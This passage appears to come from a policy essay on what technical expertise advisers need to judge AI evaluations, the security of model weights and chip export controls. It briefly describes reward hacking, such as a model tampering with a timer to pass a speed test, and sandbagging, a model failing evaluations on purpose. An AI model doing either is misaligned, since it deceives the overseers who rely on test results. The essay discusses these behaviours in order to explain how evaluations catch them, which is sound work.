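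Ordinary work is messier still, and models seem to do much worse on it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios depend on a conversion from another index of AI ability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test, in which six models tried real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and none met the group's standard for an employee.

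### Baselines, tools and versions

The people METR timed on its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long for an expert doing similar work in an ordinary job. The times are also based on little data. Nguyen and Fithian count about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite they studied, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

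*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. An adviser can therefore say with some confidence that horizons are growing quickly, but with much less confidence that a particular model's horizon is 27 hours rather than 15 or 50.

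A model's results also depend on the tools it is given. A language model only produces text, so testers run it inside a *scaffold*, a program that lets it execute commands, passes the results back and keeps it going until it finishes or runs out of budget. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable one before starting the roughly 1,000 runs of the real test. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. A report that leaves out the scaffold and the budget is hard to compare with any other, because a good scaffold can get results from a model that a poor one can't.

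Finally, the tested version of a model may differ from the one the public can use. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network built for such tests. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The result therefore shows what someone could do with these models after removing the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights and fine-tuning them, but not what an ordinary subscriber can do. A minister might reasonably ask about either, and the adviser has to notice which one the test covers.

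### How much of a score is chance

Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%. The testers could have chosen 50 other tasks of the same kind, and the score would have come out a little differently. The usual formula for the size of this variation, the *standard error*, is:

√(p × (1 − p) / N) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 46% to 74%. If testers calculated such intervals for many evaluations, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

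Suppose one model solves 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%, and another solves 35, or 70%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 0.095. The 95% confidence interval for the second model's lead runs from minus 9 to plus 29 percentage points, so the test shows no clear difference. Each model would have to attempt about 175 tasks for the interval around a ten-point lead to exclude zero.

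If both models attempted the same 50 tasks, the adviser can learn more by asking for the results task by task. In the best case for the rival, it solved the same 30 tasks as the first model plus five more. If the models were equally good, the chance of the rival solving all five tasks on which they differed would be one in 32, the same as five coin tosses all coming up heads. Including the chance that the first model solved all five instead raises this to one in 16, just short of the usual standard of one in 20. If the rival instead solved 12 tasks that the first model failed, and failed seven that the first model solved, it would still lead by five tasks, but chance could easily explain the lead.

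If the model solves nothing (p = 0), the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the testers know the true rate exactly. Partly for this reason, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making 50 failures in a row very unlikely. At a true rate of 6%, the chance of 50 failures is 0.94^50, or about 4.5%, so after 0 of 50 the true rate could still be about 6%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend and standard software can calculate, has an upper limit of 7% here because it allows for error in both directions.

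A low success rate can still be dangerous if someone can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 6% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

These calculations also assume the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and a model that fails one task in a family is more likely to fail the others, so the suite provides less information than 228 unrelated tasks would. The number of tasks at the relevant difficulty can also be much smaller. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress by leading models in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. With 14 tasks and a success rate of one half, the 95% interval runs from 24% to 76%.

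METR's own intervals are wide for the same reason. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The model was solving most of METR's tasks, and in January 2026 METR (2026) said that its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. When a model solves nearly everything, the point where its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so METR has to estimate it from the fitted curve. By May, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November update added much longer tasks.

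Equal proportional increases in the horizon also aren't equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian find that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, and that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What a pass or a fail shows

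Usually, a pass shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions. The two OpenAI models solved the institute's range, called Zero Energy, in every completed run, without human help. The designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find routes that nobody had intended. This is stronger evidence than solving a puzzle with a hidden solution. An adviser would still want to know how many runs were completed. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and ten out of ten with 74%. The adviser would also want to know how many runs didn't finish, and whether they stopped because of a technical fault or because the model got stuck.

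Some passes are false. A model asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer instead. This is *reward hacking*, getting a good score without doing what the testers wanted. METR uses keyword searches and language models to look for signs of reward hacking in its runs, and several people then review the suspicious runs. A model may also pass because it saw the answers in its training data.

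A fail is harder to interpret, because inability is only one possible cause. The model may have refused the task, used up its tokens, misread an unclear instruction or lacked a tool that a real user would give it. The scoring program may have rejected a correct answer. Some models might recognise a test and fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A model can also fail by chance. One that solves a task one time in ten will fail all six of METR's runs more than half the time.

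GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, didn't solve Zero Energy in any attempt. The adviser can conclude that it was weaker than the two newer models on this range under these conditions, but not that nobody could break into a similar network with its help. A skilled person might get it past the step where it got stuck.

A model's failure is more informative when the testers have tried harder to help it succeed. If specialists have tried several scaffolds, paid for long runs, read the records of the failures and fine-tuned the model on similar tasks, and it still can't complete the first steps, it probably lacks the ability. The standard of evidence should depend on the decision. If a model passes even a small test of a dangerous task, that is good reason to demand safeguards before release, but failing such a test is not much of a reason to do without them.

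### Judging a test without having run one

Everything so far in this section requires statistics and ML literacy but no programming. That may be enough to judge an evaluation, or only enough to sound able to judge one. Sociologists have studied this question in other fields.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, fluency in the field's language without that ability. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners. An experienced research project manager or a specialist journalist may have it. Collins and Evans believe that such people can make sound technical judgements, because experts learn much of what they know about which results to trust from each other in conversation.

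Collins had spent more than 30 years studying the physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics himself. In a test published in 2006, a physicist in the field set seven questions, such as whether a metal-bar detector keeps ringing after a wave has passed. Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them, and nine researchers in the field tried to work out which answers came from the physicist. Seven said they couldn't tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

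The result is striking, but the evidence is weak. All nine judges read the same two sets of answers, so the experiment compared one sociologist with one physicist, and a physicist who wrote differently might have been easier to recognise. Even if the judges count as nine separate tests, zero correct out of nine is compatible with a true success rate of 28%. The questions also called for short answers in words, without the mathematics that physicists use in their work. The judges tested only how well Collins could talk about detectors, and nobody asked him to diagnose a faulty one. The philosopher Evan Selinger objected in 2007 that Collins understated how much experts' knowledge depends on having and using a body.

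That objection may carry less weight for model evaluations, where most of the work consists of reading, writing and running text. The 30 years are a more serious problem for advisers. In similar tests by Collins and his colleagues, colour-blind people could usually pass as having normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch couldn't pass as having it. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, while most people seldom hear anyone talk about perfect pitch. If immersion makes the difference, an adviser who only reads a few system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, won't learn to talk as evaluators do, but one who spends two years in regular contact with them might.

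Practitioners could reply that some faults in a test are invisible to anyone who hasn't built one. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, provides good evidence for this. A program scores each repair by running tests on the code. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of the problems, and it discarded 68% of those as a result. Many problems were too vague to solve fairly, and many of the tests would have rejected correct repairs. GPT-4o scored 33% on the 500 problems in the cleaned-up version, up from 16% on the original. The developers had to read the problems and the test code to find these faults, which nobody could have seen from the scores alone.

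METR's own analysis had a subtler fault. METR fitted its curves with *regularisation*, a standard technique that pulls the fitted numbers towards zero to keep the curve from following chance variation too closely. Using it here was a mistake, and METR (2026) reported in March that correcting it had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A plausible reason is that too much regularisation makes the curve too flat, and for a model that solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A reader could understand the definition of a time horizon and still not suspect this error.

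However, outsiders found several of the weaknesses described above without running METR's tests. Anyone who downloaded the published task list could count the 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians who worked from public data, had a lot of technical skill, but it was a different kind from the skill needed to build an evaluation.

The skill needed to find a fault in an evaluation seems to depend on where the fault is. An adviser with quantitative grounding and ML literacy can find small samples, missing baselines and conclusions that go beyond the test. Finding faults in the scoring code or the analysis takes someone with working ML skill and access to the records. Talking with evaluators helps with these too, because an adviser who has heard about SWE-bench will know to ask whether anyone read the failed attempts by hand. But the adviser can't check the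 answer alone, so a government office that relies on evaluations probably needs at least one person who can.

### What coding agents change

Programming is much less of a barrier than it was even in 2025, because an adviser can describe an analysis in plain English and have a coding agent write and run it. In ErnestScribbler's check of METR's results, for example, AI wrote practically all the code, ErnestScribbler wrote the article, and both contributed ideas for the analysis.

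Someone still had to realise that METR was treating its human times as exact when they weren't. AI systems may soon be good at this too, but so far they are weaker at designing evaluations than at writing code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations as part of its November 2026 report, and that its staff judged none of them useful. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Advisers may not be able to rely for long on knowing better than the agent what makes a good test.

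There is little research on how much expertise people need to use these tools well. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the pilot compared two models, so it can't show whether a novice with a good model can match an expert. The task was also easy to check, since anyone can see whether a program runs faster.

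Two other experiments are closer to the adviser's situation. In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when an agent writes the code. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but advisers may still misjudge how much AI helps them, because they have less to judge by than these developers, who were experts working on code they knew well.

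Some dangerous errors produce no error message. Suppose an adviser asks an agent for the 95% interval around a score of 0 out of 50. If the agent uses the most common formula, the program will run normally and return an interval from 0% to 0%. The adviser might then tell a minister that the model certainly can't do the task. Someone who knows that 50 attempts can't establish a rate exactly would see the problem and ask for a Wilson interval. A good agent would probably choose the right method without being asked, but the adviser can't count on that.

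An adviser can catch some other errors by testing the program on made-up data with a known answer. For example, if the program scores a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with four options, the adviser can feed it random answers, which should score about 25%. If they score 60%, the scoring has a fault that the agent can look for.

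## What it takes to explain the security of model weights

When the AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards, the result was worrying mainly because someone else might obtain the models in that form, for example by stealing the weights. A legislator's aide will want to know how easy the theft would be and what the government could do about it. An adviser can answer with one short calculation and some general knowledge of computer security, but must distinguish theft from two other things that politicians and journalists often confuse with it.

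### An expensive set of files

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written for policymakers. The finished model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them needs only enough chips to run the model or fine-tune away its safeguards. If the files appear online, websites can take down the copies they host, but nobody can delete the ones people have already saved.

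The files are large by everyday standards but not by those of a data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte (10^12 bytes), which fits on a portable drive. Over a network link of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes:

10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Some companies store each parameter in two bytes, which doubles the time to 27 minutes. The easiest mistake is to forget that engineers measure files in bytes and network speeds in bits, which gives 100 seconds. This time the calculation uses the total number of parameters, even for a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K2, because a copy has to include all of them.

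The 13 minutes cover only the last step of a theft. The figure applies only if the thief has already reached the files and nothing slows the transfer or raises an alarm.

### Why the company can't lock them away

When a company sells a model, the servers that answer customers need their own copies of the weights, because the model uses them to produce every token. The company therefore can't protect the weights by keeping them only on a computer with no network connection, as it could with most valuable files. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips. A company with millions of users runs many such groups of chips at once, often in several data centres.

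These servers also have to stay connected to the outside world. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider's data centres often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. At 500 gigabytes a day, two days of ordinary traffic equals the size of a one-terabyte model.

Encryption protects model weights while they are stored or sent between buildings, but the weights have to be decrypted before the model can run, because chips can't do arithmetic on encrypted numbers at a useful speed. *Confidential computing* partly addresses this by having the hardware decrypt data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. Chips with some of these features are on sale, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes remaining gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips,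 for example, part of the protection depends on the host computer's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to withstand physical attacks on the chip.

### RAND's five levels

Most people who discuss the security of model weights use the vocabulary of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, lists 38 ways they might obtain the weights, and defines five security levels (SL), one for each class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

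| Level | What it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | A second login step besides the password |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
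| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The 38 routes fall into nine groups, several of which involve people, buildings or suppliers more than software. RAND stresses that strong defenses against one group don't make up for weak defenses against another. For example, an employee can still steal the weights from a company with excellent network security. An adviser who presents the subject purely as hacking will leave the aide with the wrong list of remedies.

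Level 3 means that the defences should hold against criminals and insiders but will probably fail against a capable government that makes an effort. It is easy to misread as a score of three out of five, or 60% secure. The wording for the top level, SL5, is deliberately weaker than for the others. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the best-resourced attacks. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

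The experts also disagreed about which measures the higher security levels should include. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. An adviser can fairly present SL1 and SL2 as settled practice, but SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed opinion.

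### How far companies have got

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same story as placing both below level 3. The difference matters because a company below level 3 may also be vulnerable to criminals or its own staff. An adviser can responsibly say only that unnamed sources put both companies at about level 3.

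Company promises have become weaker at the highest security levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy tied stronger security to more capable models, and that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced this with two lists, one of things it plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of things it thinks the whole industry should do. It cited RAND's judgement on SL5 as an example of what a single company can't achieve. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only in the second list, for models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the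 pace. That may be right, but a briefing based on the old policy would credit the company with a commitment it has dropped.

The names are also easy to confuse. Anthropic says it maintains "ASL-3" protections, which refers to the company's own AI Safety Level scale. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, and it includes filters against misuse as well as security. Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

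Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force, advised by security staff from several AI companies, that aims to make SL5, the highest security level, possible by 2028 or 2029. Their first draft, from March 2026, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It deals first with whatever takes longest to build, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. The weights would sit in sealed-off sections of a network with no outside connections, and a physical limit on bandwidth would keep anyone from sending them out quickly. Larger amounts of data would have to move between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

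This network is for training, research and the company's internal use. It couldn't run a model that answers the public over the internet, so the draft doesn't solve the problem of serving customers at SL5. Its writers expect the most valuable models to be those that companies use internally to automate AI research. They leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

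Laws require much less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights but lets them choose the level of protection. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes information security practices for the most advanced models. A later RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards concluded that written requirements need a capable institution to enforce them, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. For AI, the public mostly has to rely on what companies choose to publish and what their staff tell journalists.

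The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025. However, people with legitimate access have leaked weights. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after the company had shared it with selected researchers, and a model by the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because victims often take years to discover the most skilled intruders. Government experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

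### Theft, open release and distillation

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, issued a memo about Chinese companies. Lawfare quotes it as accusing them of "industrial-scale campaigns to distill US frontier AI systems". Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that the memo said foreign entities were "cracking into the United States's networks" to extract the models. A legislator who read only the Washington Examiner's version would naturally call for better network security, which would do little to stop distillation.

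In a *theft*, someone takes the weights without permission and ends up with the same model as the developer.

In an *open release*, the developer publishes the weights on purpose. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2, so anyone can download it and there is no point in guarding any particular copy. Some of the dangers are the same as after a theft, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the files back. But open release also has benefits that theft mostly lacks: researchers can examine the model, people can adapt it to neglected languages, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company. The policy question is whether a developer should publish a given model, which a security standard doesn't address.

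In *distillation*, the weights stay with the developer. Another company sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights and usually somewhat different abilities. Kratsios said that the resulting models don't match the full performance of the originals. Developers routinely distil their own models, but the technique becomes contentious when someone uses it on a competitor's model against the terms of use.

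RAND's list blurs this distinction because its 38 routes include distillation, which mimics a model, as well as ways to copy one. An adviser who relies on the list without knowing this may wrongly assume that a company at SL3 has also dealt with distillation.

The clearest illustration is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The three US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, through ordinary access points, cloud providers and resellers that hide the customer's identity. They recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with each other. None of these measures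 concerns the weights. Even if every American developer had reached SL5, the Chinese companies could have collected the same answers as long as the developers still sold access to the same models.

Distillation attacks are difficult to stop because the accounts used for them can look like those of ordinary customers. Lawfare cites Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that a distiller can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which leaves the developer with no suspicious account to close.

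A reader who follows the field could also notice a problem with the advisory's dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and well after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, or have merged two lists. The broader accusation could still be correct, but an adviser should ask about the dates before a senator repeats the claim at a hearing.

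Theft of ideas is a separate problem. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the follow-up to the report on weights, covers the methods that make training more efficient. These are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation, which a limit on bandwidth can't prevent.

### What to tell a senator's aide

Here is an explanation for an aide whose senator is considering a bill on AI security:

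> Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a set of files, called weights, that would fit on a portable drive. Anyone who copied them could run the model, remove its safety limits and pass it on, and nobody could get the copies back. The company can't keep the files offline, because the computers that answer its customers need them. In December, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out criminals but not skilled government hackers. We know of no confirmed theft, though a skilled one might go unnoticed for years. The senator could support independent security checks, or more help for the companies from the intelligence agencies. Stronger protection costs money and slows research. It also wouldn't stop Chinese companies from training their own models on our models' answers, which requires different measures, such as closing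 fake accounts.

The explanation leaves out the numbered levels because "level 3 of 5" means little without the table. It includes two sentences on distillation, which the aide didn't ask about, because the news coverage makes people likely to confuse it with weight theft. A bill that treats them as one problem would probably handle one of them badly.

Writing it took ML literacy but no programming. The writer had to know that a model needs its weights for every answer, that fine-tuning can remove safeguards, and that distillation requires only the model's answers. The rest was general security knowledge that an IT manager or a well-read journalist might have: insiders are as much of a threat as hackers, encrypted files have to be decrypted for use, and a lack of known break-ins doesn't prove there were none.

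With this knowledge alone, the adviser can't tell the aide whether a particular company really is at level 3, or whether the bill should require hardware limits on outgoing data. The adviser can still ask useful questions, such as who carried out the review, whether it covered customer-facing servers, and whether the testers simulated an attack by a dishonest employee. But judging the answers takes a security specialist, who would need to see the company's designs and code and try to break in.

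For SL4 and SL5, an ordinary specialist may not be enough. RAND found that even some senior security experts didn't know about certain tools that states use, or thought them infeasible. It recommends that companies at SL4 employ people with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. Much of the relevant information is classified, so anyone who advises the government on it also needs a security clearance. 80,000 Hours names information security and hardware as the two areas where deep expertise is unusually valuable in governance work.

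### When an explanation only frightens

Security specialists might object that explanations like this cause alarm without helping anyone decide what to do. The 13-minute figure, for example, is correct and easy to remember, but it doesn't measure how likely a theft is. A frightened aide may recommend whatever measure has been proposed, or conclude that nothing can be done.

In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) describes how a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts. He argues that a state's hackers could therefore "easily" steal the company's secrets, and concludes that America shouldn't let its companies push the frontier until they are secure. The break-in is good evidence of weak account security. But copying a terabyte of weights is harder than taking over an employee's account, and his conclusion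 depends on how much harder.

The best reply is to use the same arithmetic to explain the defence along with the danger. If the company limits the outgoing link to a hundredth of its speed, the copy takes 22 hours instead of 13 minutes, which gives the security team most of a day to notice. An aide who understands this can see why a bill might mention limits on outgoing data, and can ask what drawbacks such limits would have. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits very useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Many of the basic measures are also familiar and achievable. In its follow-up report on insights, RAND observes that the requirements at the lower security levels are close to existing industry best practice, which many leading developers may already follow.

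This doesn't fully answer the objection. The aide often then asks how likely a theft is in the next few years, and the public evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate. Saying so gives the aide less to work with than a confident guess would, but the senator can still decide whether a check by outside experts is worth its price.

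## Case histories of policies that turned on a technical detail

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips above a certain performance, and within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip that fell just under the limit. People who want more technical staff in government often argue that technical misunderstandings have already spoiled policies, and 80,000 Hours opens its review of the field with this example. It concludes that governments need more people who can make a policy's effect match its intent. However, the example doesn't establish that the officials lacked technical knowledge. They may have left the gap on purpose, given in to industry, or faced the problem that any performance limit allows chips just below it.

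### The October 2022 limits and the A800

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would presume against granting one. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
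- Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying by the number of bits puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip before the H100, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, so it met both conditions. In November 2022, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a version called the A800 in China. The A800 has the same speed and score as the A100 but exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so the A800 was legal. The H800, a similar version of the H100, was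 legal for the same reason, even though it scored 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit.

Nvidia could move quickly because it already knew the criteria for restricting chips. In August 2022, it had told investors about a government letter restricting the A100, the H100 and any future chip that matched the A100 in both speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth.

How much the lower bandwidth slows training depends on how the training is organised. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Cutting the bandwidth from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second makes each exchange take 50% longer. If exchanges took a tenth of the total time at 600, the whole job takes 5% longer. If they took half, it takes 25% longer. Engineers can reduce this delay by having the chips calculate while they exchange data.

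### The October 2023 limits and the H20

A year later, the bureau concluded that the chips below its limits could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", in words quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It dropped the bandwidth condition and introduced two measures:

*Total processing performance* (TPP) is essentially the old score with a more precise definition. *Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The second measure was meant to stop buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of smaller chips, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*. For example, if Nvidia cut an A100 into three equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 1,664, but its performance density would still be 6.0.

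The rule sorts chips into two tiers with different licensing procedures. Taking the tiers together, and using the figures that Export Compliance Daily gives for the lower one, the rule covers a data-centre chip if it has any of the following:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more

Nvidia then designed the H20. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, 1.3% below 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below 3.2. The H20 therefore meets none of the three conditions.

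| Chip | Score or TPP | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Density | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The 2023 rule worked much better than the first one. The A800 had all of the A100's processing power, while the H20 has about 15% of the H100's. But neither rule limited how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 reads at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. A chip has to read the model's active weights from memory to write each token, so the H20 can generate text faster than the H100 for some uses. Memory speed mattered more from late 2024, when models began to write long chains of reasoning before answering.

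In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it could no longer use. In July, the government said it would grant the licences. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further and allowed case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as the H200. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. None of these policy changes followed from a discovery about how the chips work.

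### Renting the chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could still rent time on them in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. For years, export controls didn't apply to this because the chips never entered China and the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't consider providing computing power through the cloud to be an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion from January 2009, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014.

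On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the Congressional Record. The bill would have authorised the government to extend export controls to remote access if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It wouldn't have closed the loophole directly, although 80,000 Hours describes the vote as one to close it. Three days after the vote, the administration's new policy on chip sales to China, which loosened the controls, appeared in the Federal Register.

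The bill reached the Senate on 13 January and went to the Banking Committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed that as the latest action in June. That month, two House members introduced a more modest bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

In November, the Commerce Department acted without waiting for the Senate. Its new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It leaves the cloud service itself alone and controls the chips inside the data centre. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US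 arms embargo, or to such a company's subsidiary. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. (Anyone searching the rule for "artificial intelligence" will find little, because an executive order has replaced the term with "Super Intelligence".)

"Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). An adviser can convert this into chips:

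12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

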